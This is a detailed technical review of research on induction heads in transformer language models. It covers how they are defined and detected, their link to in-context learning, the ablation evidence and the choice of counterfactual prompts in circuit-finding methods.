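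They had also set V-composition aside because each instance looked small, but many small ones might add up. To test this, they recorded the model's attention patterns, then ran it again with those patterns fixed and every head's output withheld, leaving only the direct path from the current token to the logits. Each later run added back the head outputs recorded in the previous run, which allowed chains one head longer. Chains of two heads reduced the loss only slightly. Heads acting alone mattered much more, particularly those in the second layer. Because the attention patterns were fixed, the test measures the effect of V-composition but not of Q- or K-composition.

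This analysis explains one small model well, but it leaves out MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues still wrote that induction heads appeared to be a central driver of in-context learning in language models of all sizes, and left the evidence for that to the next paper.

### Defining the heads by what they do

Identifying induction heads from their weights became impractical in larger models, because MLPs complicate the analysis. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The definition does not specify which of the two routes described earlier a head uses.

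The original papers used repeated sequences of random tokens to rule out a simpler kind of copying. In "She made tea. He drank a cup of", a head could attend to "tea" because tea is a likely thing to drink, even though "tea" has not followed "of" before. With random tokens, no candidate is more plausible than another, so a head that reliably finds the right one must be using the repetition.

Olsson and colleagues compute the prefix-matching score by drawing 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common, and writing the sequence four times after a starting token. The score is the average share of attention that a head gives to tokens that followed the current token in earlier copies. A perfect induction head would score 1, and a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.03.

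Their printed wording for this is confusing because it describes the head as attending to tokens that "were followed by" the current token, which at the last Sam would mean John, not Rachel. A correction in September 2022 seems to have introduced the error by replacing "preceded by", which was right. The recipe in their appendix has the same problem. Their explanation makes clear that they mean the head attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next, but anyone who programs the score from the literal wording will measure the wrong position.

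The copying score is based on a head's direct effect on the logits, measured on a sequence of 25 random tokens. The average change is subtracted and negative values are set to zero. The score then depends on the share of the remaining increase that goes to the attended token rather than to other tokens in the sample. It runs from −1, if the head raises only the logits of other tokens, to 1, if it raises only the logit of the attended token. Each score is averaged over 10 examples.

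The copying score can miss some heads. It measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, so a head whose output later layers must process may score low. Olsson and colleagues also forgot to include the starting token in this test, and they report that this gave unusually low scores to some heads that match prefixes on real text.

In small attention-only models, the prefix-matching and copying scores agreed well with the eigenvalue measures, so in those models the behavioural definition picks out heads with the known mechanism. Neither score has a natural cut-off, although a clear group of heads scores far above chance. Olsson and colleagues also found that a few heads in their models with more than 16 layers match prefixes but have negative copying scores. These heads find the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, but do not promote it.

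### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. The small models had 1 to 6 layers, some with MLPs and some without. The full-scale models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. They trained each model only once.

In models with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly. Until about 2.5 billion training tokens, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower than at the 50th. By about 5 billion tokens the difference had grown to roughly 0.4 nats, and it stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th.

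Prefix-matching scores rose in the same window, when induction heads formed. The loss curve also had a visible bump there, the only place where it steepened again. Olsson and colleagues call this transition the phase change. In large models it comes perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training. In the one-layer model no induction heads formed, the loss curve had no bump, and in-context learning never developed much.

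The changes in predictions for individual tokens fit this explanation. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions for the Harry Potter paragraph before and after the phase change. "Dursleys" occurs several times, and the model became much better at predicting its last token from the ones before. But it became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs Dursley" had already appeared twice and the model wrongly predicted "Dursley" again. A head that copies what followed "Mrs" earlier would cause this mistake, whereas better general knowledge of English would not.

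Even so, induction heads and better in-context learning could appear together without one causing the other. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point to make heads in different layers work together, and that induction heads may be only one of several results. They also point out that a steady score of 0.4 nats doesn't imply a steady mechanism, because predictions at the 50th token keep improving and further gains may come from something else.

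The timing of induction-head formation is also less exact in large models. The small models have a snapshot about every 50 million tokens, while the full-scale models have only 14 or 15 in all, with the number of training steps doubling each time. For models of up to 16 layers, this puts snapshots at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion.

The reported timing of the phase change also varies within the paper. In the technical details, it occurs at 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models. This affects one of the paper's checks. Olsson and colleagues looked for a scheduled change in the training settings that might have caused the transition and found none, but the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which is inside this earlier window.

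The measure of in-context learning compares a model's predictions at the 50th and 500th tokens, so it leaves out any advantage gained earlier. After the phase change, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model score about the same, even though the large model predicts better at every position, because it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. So even if induction heads explained the entire 0.4-nat difference between the 50th and 500th tokens, they might not explain what makes large models better at using a prompt.

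### Making induction easier

To go beyond coincidence, Olsson and colleagues trained models with smeared keys, which remove the need for an earlier layer. In these models the key at position j is

k′(j) = σ(α) k(j) + (1 − σ(α)) k(j−1).

Here k(j) is the ordinary key at position j, and σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. If σ(α) is 0.1, the key at Rachel's position is one-tenth Rachel's and nine-tenths Sam's, so a query for "Sam" matches it. The values are not smeared, so the head still copies "Rachel".

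With smeared keys, even a one-layer model went through the phase change and developed in-context learning. A two-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change earlier than an ordinary two-layer model. The smeared-key and ordinary models had the same training schedule, so the learning rate alone can't have determined the timing.

The one-layer result also shows that induction can produce a large improvement without any other cooperation between heads. In a one-layer model no head can read another's output, yet the improvement appeared once the keys contained the previous token. Ordinary models with many layers could still develop other kinds of cooperation that contribute as much, and Olsson and colleagues tested smeared keys only in models with one or two layers. They therefore rated this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones.

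### Removing heads

The paper's strongest evidence comes from ablation. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing one head at a time from small models at different points in training. They first ran a model normally and saved its attention patterns. In a second run, they replaced one head's output with zeros and forced all heads to keep the saved patterns. This method isolates what a head's output contributes through the values and logits. Removing a previous-token head can therefore look harmless, because the induction head that depends on it still attends to the right place.

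In small attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Ablations are easy to interpret in these models because the logits are, apart from a rescaling, a sum of contributions from each head and from the current token, and only the heads add information from earlier text.

Removing most of the other heads raised the in-context learning score. This can happen even when predictions get worse, because the score is the difference between the loss early in the context and the loss later on. Suppose that ablating a head raises the loss at the 50th token from 3.0 to 3.3 and at the 500th from 2.6 to 2.7. Both predictions are worse, but the difference has grown from 0.4 to 0.6. A longer context can compensate for some of the damage to ordinary prediction. The score therefore doesn't measure an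 ability directly, though a fall in it after ablating induction heads is still informative.

The evidence is less clear in models with MLPs. An MLP may combine the outputs of two heads and do nearly as well with only one, so removing either head would understate its importance. An MLP may also malfunction when its usual input changes, even if the missing head did nothing important. The results also include unexplained exceptions, such as an induction head in the six-layer model with MLPs whose removal changed the score in the opposite direction from the others.

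Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on the full-scale models. They estimate that the compute needed for a complete set grows as N^1.33, where N is the number of parameters, so a model 100 times larger would need about 460 times as much. The most direct kind of evidence is therefore missing for the models that the broad claim is mostly about.

### The case for large models

Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on the full-scale models, so their evidence there is indirect. In their largest model, they found heads that repeat random tokens and also help with translation or match abstract patterns, which makes it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying.

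They also argued from the mechanism that a head that finds earlier uses of a token and copies what followed should predict better as the text gets longer, because it has more cases to draw on. In two-layer attention-only models, the only rival explanation they could see was that heads copy earlier tokens without checking what came before them. One-layer models have plenty of these copying heads but still lack the large improvement. This is a convincing argument that induction heads contribute something, but it gives no way to estimate how much.

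The remaining step is to extrapolate from small models to large ones. Both go through similar phase changes, gain about the same amount of in-context learning, and form induction heads, so the simplest assumption is that the same mechanism is at work. Olsson and colleagues think the best objection is that larger models have room for more kinds of cooperation between heads. These might form at the same time and together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

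They graded their own evidence by the size and type of model, giving the strongest argument in each case:

| Claim about in-context learning | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

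"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as "medium". This is the disputed claim, and the rating seems generous. It rests on induction heads forming at the same point in training as in-context learning improves, a coincidence observed with few snapshots. The paper grades its other evidence for the claim lower: the smeared-key experiment as weak evidence, the examples of induction heads' behavior as plausibility, and the extrapolation from small models as analogy.

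### Two replications

Olsson and colleagues invited outside researchers to comment and published two replications with the paper. Adam Scherlis reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had reliably found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models. His group replaced a head's attention scores with the scores it would have if it did exactly what it was supposed to do, then checked how much of its usefulness remained.

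The measure compares two increases in loss. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.20 nats, and running it with the idealised scores raises it by only 0.07, the idealised version recovers 0.13 of the 0.20, or 65 per cent. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99 per cent. For the induction head, attending to the starting token and to exact matches of one token recovered about 65 per cent. Adding matches of two tokens recovered another 10 per cent.

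The short description of a previous-token head is therefore almost complete, but the one for an induction head leaves out about a third of what the head contributes, or a quarter if the description includes longer matches. Redwood also found that induction heads did some fuzzy matching of tokens with similar meanings when copying. These results come from the smallest models that have induction heads, where the simple account should work best.

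Tom Lieberum applied the behavioural test to two public models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and found potential induction heads mostly from the middle layers onward. Head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, was a clear example. When he repeated the Harry Potter paragraph, almost every token in the second copy attended, in that head, to the token after its first occurrence. His comment shows that such heads also exist outside Anthropic's models, but he didn't ablate them and so couldn't say how much they matter in those models.

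### Several heads that form at once

Induction heads can replace one another when one is removed, much as the name-copying heads do in IOI. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, examined this in a two-layer attention-only model trained on a small artificial task. The model was given two labelled images, then a third image from the same class as one of them, and had to output the matching label. The labels changed from one example to the next, so memorising them did not help.

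The model first reached 50 per cent accuracy by choosing between the two labels at random, then improved suddenly to 99.99 per cent. All of its second-layer heads showed some induction behaviour. Removing any one of the weaker heads had almost no effect, which made each look useless, but together they could replace the strongest. The model was still right about 98 per cent of the time without the strongest head, and did about as well with that head alone.

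Several previous-token heads were redundant in the same way, and each could connect to several induction heads, and each induction head to several of them. This suggests that ablating one head at a time may understate how much induction heads contribute as a group. Olsson and colleagues had warned of this problem, so the later work favours their claim on this point.

Singh and colleagues also examined why the change is sudden. They trained models in which part of the computation worked perfectly from the start and watched how the rest developed. They concluded that three parts have to develop: the previous-token head, the matching and the copying. When they supplied two of these, the model learned the third gradually. When it had to learn all three, it made almost no progress for a long time and then improved quickly.

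A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. In it, a, b and c are the strengths of the three parts, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)², which is zero when all three equal 1. Training changes a at a rate proportional to bc(1 − abc). If all three start at 0.1, that rate is about 0.01. If a is 0.1 but b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, or about 90 times as fast. Each part improves slowly while the others are weak, so all three stay small until their product is large enough to reduce the loss noticeably.

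The model also predicts that harder data should delay particular parts of the circuit, and Singh and colleagues observed this. More image classes slowed the matching, and more labels slowed the copying, which researchers had previously mostly treated as the easy part.

This gives the phase change an ordinary explanation, at least in a small model on an artificial task. It doesn't settle whether induction heads cause all the improvement that appears with them. Another mechanism that used the same previous-token heads couldn't work until those heads had formed, so it might appear at about the same time.

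### A different kind of head for few-shot tasks

Prompts that teach a task by example pose the most direct challenge to the broad claim. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model should answer "slow". People often call this ability in-context learning too, or few-shot learning, because the prompt has only a few examples. An induction head that copies literally helps little here, because "slow" doesn't appear in the prompt.

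Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task itself, such as "give the opposite". To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer demonstrated the task, then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. If this made the right answer more likely, the head had supplied information about the task.

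A study of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters compared the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score with the top 2 per cent by function-vector score. The two sets did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the others. The two properties were still related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

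Yin and Steinhardt found that removing the top induction heads reduced accuracy on few-shot tasks more than removing random heads did, which agrees with earlier studies. Most of this effect disappeared when they spared the induction heads that were also among the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy a lot, even when they spared the top induction heads.

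In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, induction heads and function-vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, and the gap in favour of function-vector heads grew with model size. This makes it hard to extrapolate from small models to large ones. Yin and Steinhardt describe the earlier evidence too narrowly, as coming from attention-only models of one to three layers. Olsson and colleagues observed models of up to 13 billion parameters, but they ablated only small ones, so the objection about size still applies.

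Yin and Steinhardt's choice of tasks favours function-vector heads, because the right answer is not in the prompt and so literal induction can't copy it. This doesn't make the finding wrong, since few-shot learning usually requires more than copying, but we can infer little from it about prompts where copying gives the right answer.

They also repeated Olsson and colleagues' loss comparison. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this measure more than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind did not have much more effect than removing random heads.

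The result for small models is hard to reconcile with the earlier ablations, which found that induction heads had a strong causal role in small models with MLPs. Unlike the earlier researchers, Yin and Steinhardt ablated groups of heads at once, replaced their outputs with averages instead of zeros, and spared any that also ranked high for function vectors. They also identified induction heads only by where they attend, without testing whether they copy. Any of these differences might explain the conflict, and finding out which would require running both methods on the same models.

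Induction heads may help function-vector heads develop. In the seven models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy started to improve when induction heads appeared and kept improving. Many heads that ended as strong function-vector heads had scored high for induction earlier, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

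Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that the same heads might do both jobs throughout training, with their induction scores falling only because they attend to more things. A good test, which they leave to future work, would be to prevent induction heads from forming and see whether function-vector heads still appear.

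### How much of the claim remains

Part of the disagreement is about what "in-context learning" means. Olsson and colleagues distinguished few-shot learning from lower loss later in a text and said they were measuring the latter. On that measure, induction heads still look important in models of moderate size, and more important than function-vector heads, but no experiment here shows that they account for most of the effect in a large model. If in-context learning means few-shot learning, the claim that induction heads account for most of it is probably false for large models, at least if it refers to heads that only do induction. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues say the ablations provide causal support only in the attention-only model, which is a fair reading.

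The narrower findings have held up much better. Induction heads exist in models from several developers, and researchers can find them with a simple test on random tokens. In two-layer attention-only models, researchers can also trace from the weights how the heads work. These findings don't depend on how much induction heads contribute to few-shot learning.

The original evidence is incomplete even for literal sequence completion. Olsson and colleagues scored heads individually on repeated random tokens and measured the effect of removing them on ordinary text. They did not test whether a large model could still finish a repeated list without its induction heads.

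## Why circuit researchers use the task as a standard test

Rai and colleagues call sequence completion the canonical task for studying induction-head circuits. In their survey, Barez and colleagues use induction heads for three case studies, on extracting features, on finding circuits and on how mechanisms form in training. The argument for trying out a new interpretability method on this task goes roughly as follows:

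- Researchers already know the mechanism, so they can check what the method finds.
- With random tokens, knowledge of words is no help, so a model can succeed only by using the repetition.
- A short program can write as many prompts as anyone wants, and it knows the right answer to each.
- Nearly every transformer with two or more layers develops induction heads, so researchers can repeat the test on many models.

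These premises are true enough to make the task useful for checking whether a method works before applying it to a behaviour that nobody understands. But researchers understand the mechanism less completely than the usual diagram suggests, and models rarely give the right answer on some versions of the task.

### Checking a method against a known mechanism

Knowing the mechanism helps most when a method gets part of it wrong. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, began with a ranking of heads that uses no information about any task. For each head, Xu collected the output at the last position over 2,000 prompts and measured how many independent directions these outputs take. The measure, called the participation ratio, is

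PR = exp(−Σ p(i) ln p(i)),

where p(i) is the share of the outputs' total squared size that lies in direction i. A head that writes in the same direction on every prompt scores 1, and a head whose outputs spread equally over 20 directions scores 20. Heads that always attend to the starting token therefore score low, while heads that copy a different token each time score high. Xu added up each head's excess over 1 through training and ranked the heads by the total.

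Xu then screened every head for prefix matching. To pass, a head had to attend to the position holding the answer at least 50 times as strongly as to other positions. (The printed formula divides by an equal share of the attention, which would cap the ratio at about 255 in these 256-token prompts. Since Xu reports ratios far above that, the divisor was presumably the attention that other positions actually received.)

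In Pythia 410M, a public model with 384 heads, 11 heads passed the screen, but only 3 were among the 30 highest in the ranking. Removing the six highest-ranked heads reduced accuracy from 3.7 to 2.1 per cent, while removing the 11 that passed the screen reduced it to zero. Because there was a known pattern to look for, Xu could see that the ranking had missed most of the circuit. On a task with an unknown mechanism, the six heads could easily have been mistaken for a circuit that explains a bit less than half of the behaviour.

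Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split each weight matrix of GPT-2 small into 6,144 components, each of which reads one direction and writes another. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", an induction head attends from the second "John" to "went". Cao and colleagues found a query component that is active on names and a key component that is active on tokens following a name. Deleting both from the weights removed the induction pattern entirely.

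That explanation is incomplete. The mechanism needs a key that represents "after John" specifically, because a key for "after a name" would match "and", which follows "Mary", just as well as "went". Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method found no component for "after John", and suggest that using more components per matrix might reveal one. If the mechanism had not already been known, they would have had little reason to keep looking after the deletion succeeded, because the explanation would have seemed complete.

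### How complete the known mechanism is

Redwood Research tested the standard account of induction heads with causal scrubbing, a method for checking an explanation's claims about what doesn't matter. For example, if a head's values supposedly depend only on the token it attends to, the researchers replace everything else that feeds into those values with what the model computes on unrelated text. If the claim is right, the model's predictions shouldn't get worse.

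The model had two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Redwood used 300-token pieces of real web text and measured the loss only after certain tokens, chosen because induction tends to predict what follows them better than word-pair statistics do. The normal loss there was 0.160. Running the two induction heads on unrelated text raised it to 0.213. The difference, 0.053, is how much the heads lower the loss when they run on the real text instead of unrelated text. Redwood scored an explanation by the percentage of this difference that remained when only the parts marked as important ran on the real text.

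The standard account, in which only the keys depend on an earlier head, recovered just 35 per cent. Redwood then refined the explanation step by step:

| What the induction heads use, according to the hypothesis | Queries alone | Keys alone | Values alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
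| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also three first-layer heads, treated as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also some exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

In every row, the joint figure is close to the product of the three separate ones. For the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. The joint figure is low because testing three partly accurate claims together compounds their errors, not because two-thirds of the account is wrong.

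The weakest claim was that the induction heads form their queries directly from the current token as it enters the model. Three first-layer heads attend strongly to copies of the current token, including earlier ones. Because a copy holds the same token, attending to it has almost the same effect as attending to the current position, so these heads mostly transform the token's representation before the induction heads read it. A hypothesis that includes this transformation recovers nearly all of the query's contribution.

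The last refinement concerns the previous-token head, which doesn't always attend to the previous token. After "a", it tends to attend two places back. In "I've", where the tokenizer had split the apostrophe into two tokens, it skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". Redwood wrote a simple rule for such cases and recovered slightly more.

The researchers also tried leaving the previous-token head and the three other heads intact, which recovered 91 per cent. They preferred the version that recovered 86 per cent because it was more specific. A hypothesis that leaves the whole model intact would recover 100 per cent and explain nothing, so a higher percentage is not automatically better.

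These results complicate the use of the standard induction circuit to check new methods. Suppose that a new method returns the previous-token head, the induction heads and the three heads that attend to copies of the current token. A comparison with the standard diagram would count the last three heads as mistakes, even though they belong to this model's circuit and omitting them would make the result less accurate.

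The original researchers probably never thought the diagram was complete. When Redwood described the experiment to some of them and asked how much of the loss the simple account would recover, they guessed roughly right. The known mechanism is therefore better used as a minimum list of the parts a method should find than as a complete one. To identify any other parts, researchers have to intervene on the particular model.

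### What random tokens rule out

Cao and colleagues suspected that a component in the output matrix of an induction head was part of the induction mechanism, based on the text on which it was active. They tested this with random tokens. For each of four prompts, they drew 60 random tokens and printed the list twice after a starting token, giving 240 positions in the first copies and 240 in the second. They scored each component by subtracting its average strength on the first copies from its average strength on the second. The suspected component ranked fifth among those that read at least a quarter of their input from that head.

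The test needs no human labels, and accidental repeats are rare. A list of 60 tokens contains 1,770 pairs, so with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, about 3.5 per cent of lists would contain the same token twice by chance.

But the score can't distinguish induction from the simpler operation of detecting repeated tokens, because every token in the second copy is a repeat. A component that simply grows stronger with position would also get some credit, because the second copy comes later in the prompt. A list of 120 different random tokens would control for position.

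Cao and colleagues have a separate test for duplicates, in which the second copy contains the same 60 tokens in a random order. Induction components should still be active on this test, even though the sequence no longer repeats. In the prompt "David Mary John Sam John David Sam Mary", an induction head at the second "David" attends to "Mary", which followed the first "David", and so supports the wrong answer, because the next token is "Sam".

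Shuffling removes longer matches and makes the prediction wrong, but leaves the single-token match in place. With 60 tokens, only about one neighbouring pair per prompt survives the shuffle on average, so the model's accuracy should collapse even if the induction heads are as active as before. A component that scores well on both tests could be detecting duplicates or carrying the token that followed the first occurrence. Changing that token separates the two better, because it should change the output of a component that carries the token but not that of a duplicate detector.

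Tests on random tokens are also weak evidence of how much a model uses induction on ordinary text. Xu checked this in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. On web text, removing the four heads found with random tokens reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers. This is good evidence that the heads matter on ordinary text, but weaker evidence that they matter because of induction. Xu selected positions where the next token had appeared earlier in the text, without requiring that it had followed the current token there, so a head that copies any earlier token could also help.

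### Removing the heads from larger models

Xu ran the test missing from Olsson and colleagues' work, removing induction heads from models with up to 7 billion parameters and measuring how often the models still completed a repetition. Each of the 2,000 prompts has the form

[filler] A B [filler] A,

where A and B are random tokens and the whole prompt is 256 tokens long. The model is right if its top prediction is B.

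| Model | Accuracy before | Heads removed | Accuracy after | After removing random heads instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M model with GPT-2's design | 16.1% | 6 | 0.85% | 10.6% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 3 | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 3 | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 4 | 0% | 1.30% |

Xu also removed previous-token heads, which should disable induction heads by leaving them without usable keys. Removing eight of them from Pythia 1B reduced accuracy from 4.05 per cent to zero, as the standard mechanism predicts. Removing nine from OLMo reduced it from 1.00 per cent to zero, and removing eight from OLMoE reduced it from 4.80 to 0.30 per cent.

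The starting figures are surprisingly low for a behaviour that is supposed to appear in nearly every transformer. Pythia 1B completes only 81 of 2,000 prompts correctly, or 4.05 per cent. That is still far above chance, since B comes from a range of 9,900 tokens and a guess within that range would be right about 0.01 per cent of the time.

The design of the prompts probably explains most of this. Only one pair of tokens repeats, and a single match must stand out among 256 positions. With the score of 5 from the earlier invented example, the match would get only 0.37 of the attention. The model also can't use a longer match, because the token before the last A is different from the one before the first. Nothing earlier in the prompt has repeated, so there is no sign that this text is likely to repeat.

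A list is much easier to complete when the prompt prints it in full two or three times. GPT-2 small answered all of Rai and colleagues' simplest prompts correctly, while the model of the same design in Xu's test got 16.1 per cent right. The two models had different training data, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

In one run, Xu removed 11 randomly chosen heads from Pythia 1B and accuracy rose from 4.05 to 36.05 per cent. Across eight other random selections of heads, accuracy averaged 8.02 per cent and ranged from 0.65 to 28.30 per cent. Since accuracy could rise when heads were removed, the model must already have had more of the ability than its answers showed. Presumably something else in the model usually outweighs the answer that the induction heads support. Xu tried several more ablations but could not identify a consistent cause.

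The control is hard to interpret in Pythia 1B. The table's control figure, 4.40 per cent, comes from a single random choice of heads, and another choice might have given a quite different figure. One random set of 11 heads reduced accuracy to 0.65 per cent, not far above the result of removing the three induction heads. In OLMoE, the random heads account for 3.5 of the 4.8 points lost.

The control for the previous-token heads is also in doubt, because Xu reports the same three figures for it as for the induction-head control, 4.40, 2.20 and 1.30 per cent. A matched control should remove the same number of heads from the same layers as its experiment, and the two experiments removed different numbers of heads, mostly from different layers. Identical results in all three models suggest that Xu reused the earlier figures, in which case the previous-token experiment has no matched control.

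The finding is still plausible, because accuracy fell almost to zero in every model and the known mechanism gives an independent reason to expect this. But the experiment covers only the few prompts on which each model succeeded, so it doesn't show why the model failed on the others. A repeated list on which the model is nearly always right would be a stronger test. The random prompts were too hard to be useful for Xu's smallest models, which have 51 million parameters, so Xu trained and tested those models on sentences about a secret code word instead.

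Xu's results are also relevant to the objection that redundant heads can hide the effect of an ablation. Three of the six heads that Xu removed from the 124-million-parameter model were previous-token heads, and removing any one of these alone lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. Removing eight previous-token heads together from Pythia 1B left no correct answers. Someone who didn't know the mechanism and tested heads only one at a time might therefore wrongly conclude that previous-token heads are unimportant. Xu knew the mechanism, and therefore which heads to remove as a group. Researchers studying an unfamiliar task don't have this guide, so a method that tests one head at a time may work worse there than its results on induction suggest.

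### Choosing the counterfactual prompt

Methods that search for circuits automatically usually build on activation patching, so they need a second, counterfactual prompt for every original. According to Xu, ACDC, an algorithm Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, removes edges from the model's graph step by step. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each edge, which is much faster than testing every edge separately. Rai and colleagues average such estimates over 600 prompts and keep the edges with the highest scores. These methods can only find differences between the two prompts.

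Consider the standard mechanism on "David Mary John Sam Rachel David Mary John Sam" with three possible second prompts. One changes only the answer: "David Mary John Sam Peter David Mary John Sam". Another renames both Sam and Rachel wherever they occur: "David Mary John Paul Peter David Mary John Paul". The last contains no repeat: "Tom Anna Luke Paul Peter David Mary John Sam". If the induction head matches one token and does nothing else, replacing its inputs has these effects:

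| Taken from the second prompt | Only the answer changed | Names changed in both copies | No repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Rachel | No match | Rachel |
| Keys | Rachel | No match | No match |
| Query and keys together | Rachel | Rachel | No match |
| Values | Peter | Peter | Peter |

Changing only the answer shows the copying part of the mechanism but not the matching part. The head attends to the fifth position in both prompts, so replacing its query or keys makes no difference.

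A researcher can reveal the matching half by changing the name in both copies, then replacing only the query or only the key with the one from the second prompt. Either replacement alone breaks the match, because "Paul" doesn't match "Sam". If both the query and the key come from the second prompt, they match, so the head attends to the fifth position as before and copies "Rachel".

This matters for faithfulness because measuring it involves replacing everything outside the circuit at once. A circuit might include the route by which "Rachel" reaches the output but none of the routes that supply the query and keys. With the renamed prompt, those missing routes would supply a query and keys that match each other, so the circuit would answer correctly and could score close to 1 without any of the parts that find the answer. Adding only the correct route for the query would make the circuit perform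 worse, because the query would then match "Sam" while the keys still encoded "Paul".

The prompt without a repeat exposes this mistake, because nothing matches when the query and keys both come from it. It still doesn't reveal the query route, because both prompts end in "Sam", so a researcher would need another prompt that changes the last token instead. No single second prompt reveals every part, so using two or three would be safer than looking for the best one.

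Rai and colleagues write that in their counterfactual prompts "the induction signal is broken throughout". Their own examples don't fit this description. For the prompt "David Mary Hanna Sam Tom David Mary John Sam Rachel David Mary Hanna Sam", they replace Hanna with one new name in both places and Tom with another. With Peter and Alice as the new names, the result is

David Mary Peter Sam Alice David Mary John Sam Rachel David Mary Peter Sam.

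Both prompts have the repetition structure 1 2 3 4 5 1 2 6 4 7 1 2 3 4, and the right answer in both is token 5. Only that token changes, from Tom to Alice. The rule for the simplest prompts, described earlier, also preserves the repetition.

Elsewhere, Rai and colleagues describe the aim as breaking the cue that distinguishes the right answer, which is closer to what the prompt does. Patching the query with information about Peter while the keys still contain Hanna removes the second match, so Tom and Rachel tie. The prompt can therefore isolate the step that decides between the two earlier occurrences of Sam, but not the match on Sam itself, because Sam appears in the same positions in both prompts.

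The wrong answers listed for this prompt may hide part of the effect. The printed list has Mary (twice), John, Sam and David but not Rachel, the only serious competitor. Suppose full attention to a name raises its logit by 10, as before. When the second match is lost, Tom's lead over Rachel falls from about 9.9 to zero, but its lead over the listed names falls only to about 4.7. A circuit that gives Tom and Rachel equal logits would then get nearly half the full score. If the printed list is accurate, adding Rachel would make the measure much more informative.

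Renaming both copies of a name keeps the repeat, which also hides duplicate-token heads that pass on positions. In the position-based mechanism described earlier, such a head finds the first Sam and passes on its position, 4. If both Sams become Paul, the head finds the first Paul and passes on the same position, so replacing its original output with its output from the renamed prompt changes nothing, even though the mechanism depends on it. In a prompt without a repeat, the head has no earlier copy to find, so using its output from that prompt does change the result. Since GPT-2 small may use this mechanism, circuits found with renamed prompts could be missing some of the mechanism's heads.

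For indirect object identification, Rai and colleagues replace only the second "John", which removes the duplicate. Their faithfulness scores for the two tasks therefore use different kinds of baseline. In sequence completion, the circuit is given everything the two prompts share, including the fact that the text repeats, while in indirect object identification it must itself supply the information about the repeated name. This difference doesn't invalidate either score, but it is a reason not to take a higher score on sequence completion as a sign that the mechanism is better understood.

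### Does success on an easy case mean much?

A method may do well on induction because the mechanism is unusually simple. The heads have a distinctive attention pattern, and there are often only a few of them. Other behaviours may involve many components with no recognisable pattern.

Some evidence supports this worry. Xu's screen for induction worked in every larger model tested, because induction heads attend to the same place in all of them. For more complex tasks, including indirect object identification, Xu reports that the attention pattern that matters most differs between model families, so a screen that works in one family may not work in another.

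Rai and colleagues' own method also did much better on the easy comparison. It groups prompts by which edges matter for them, then looks for a circuit in each group. They gave it an unlabeled mixture of sequence completion and indirect object identification prompts for GPT-2 small, and it formed seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. Circuits from the sequence completion groups were highly faithful on sequence completion and scored near zero on almost all the other prompts. When they divided the prompts at random instead, the circuits worked on both tasks, so the separation came from the grouping.

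Finding different mechanisms within one task is harder than separating two very different tasks. Rai and colleagues' method did the latter perfectly, but that gave little indication of how it would perform within a task. Across their four tasks, they compared 136 pairs of prompt types. The method kept the two types mostly apart in the seven pairs with the clearest differences. In the other 129, the circuits it found were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

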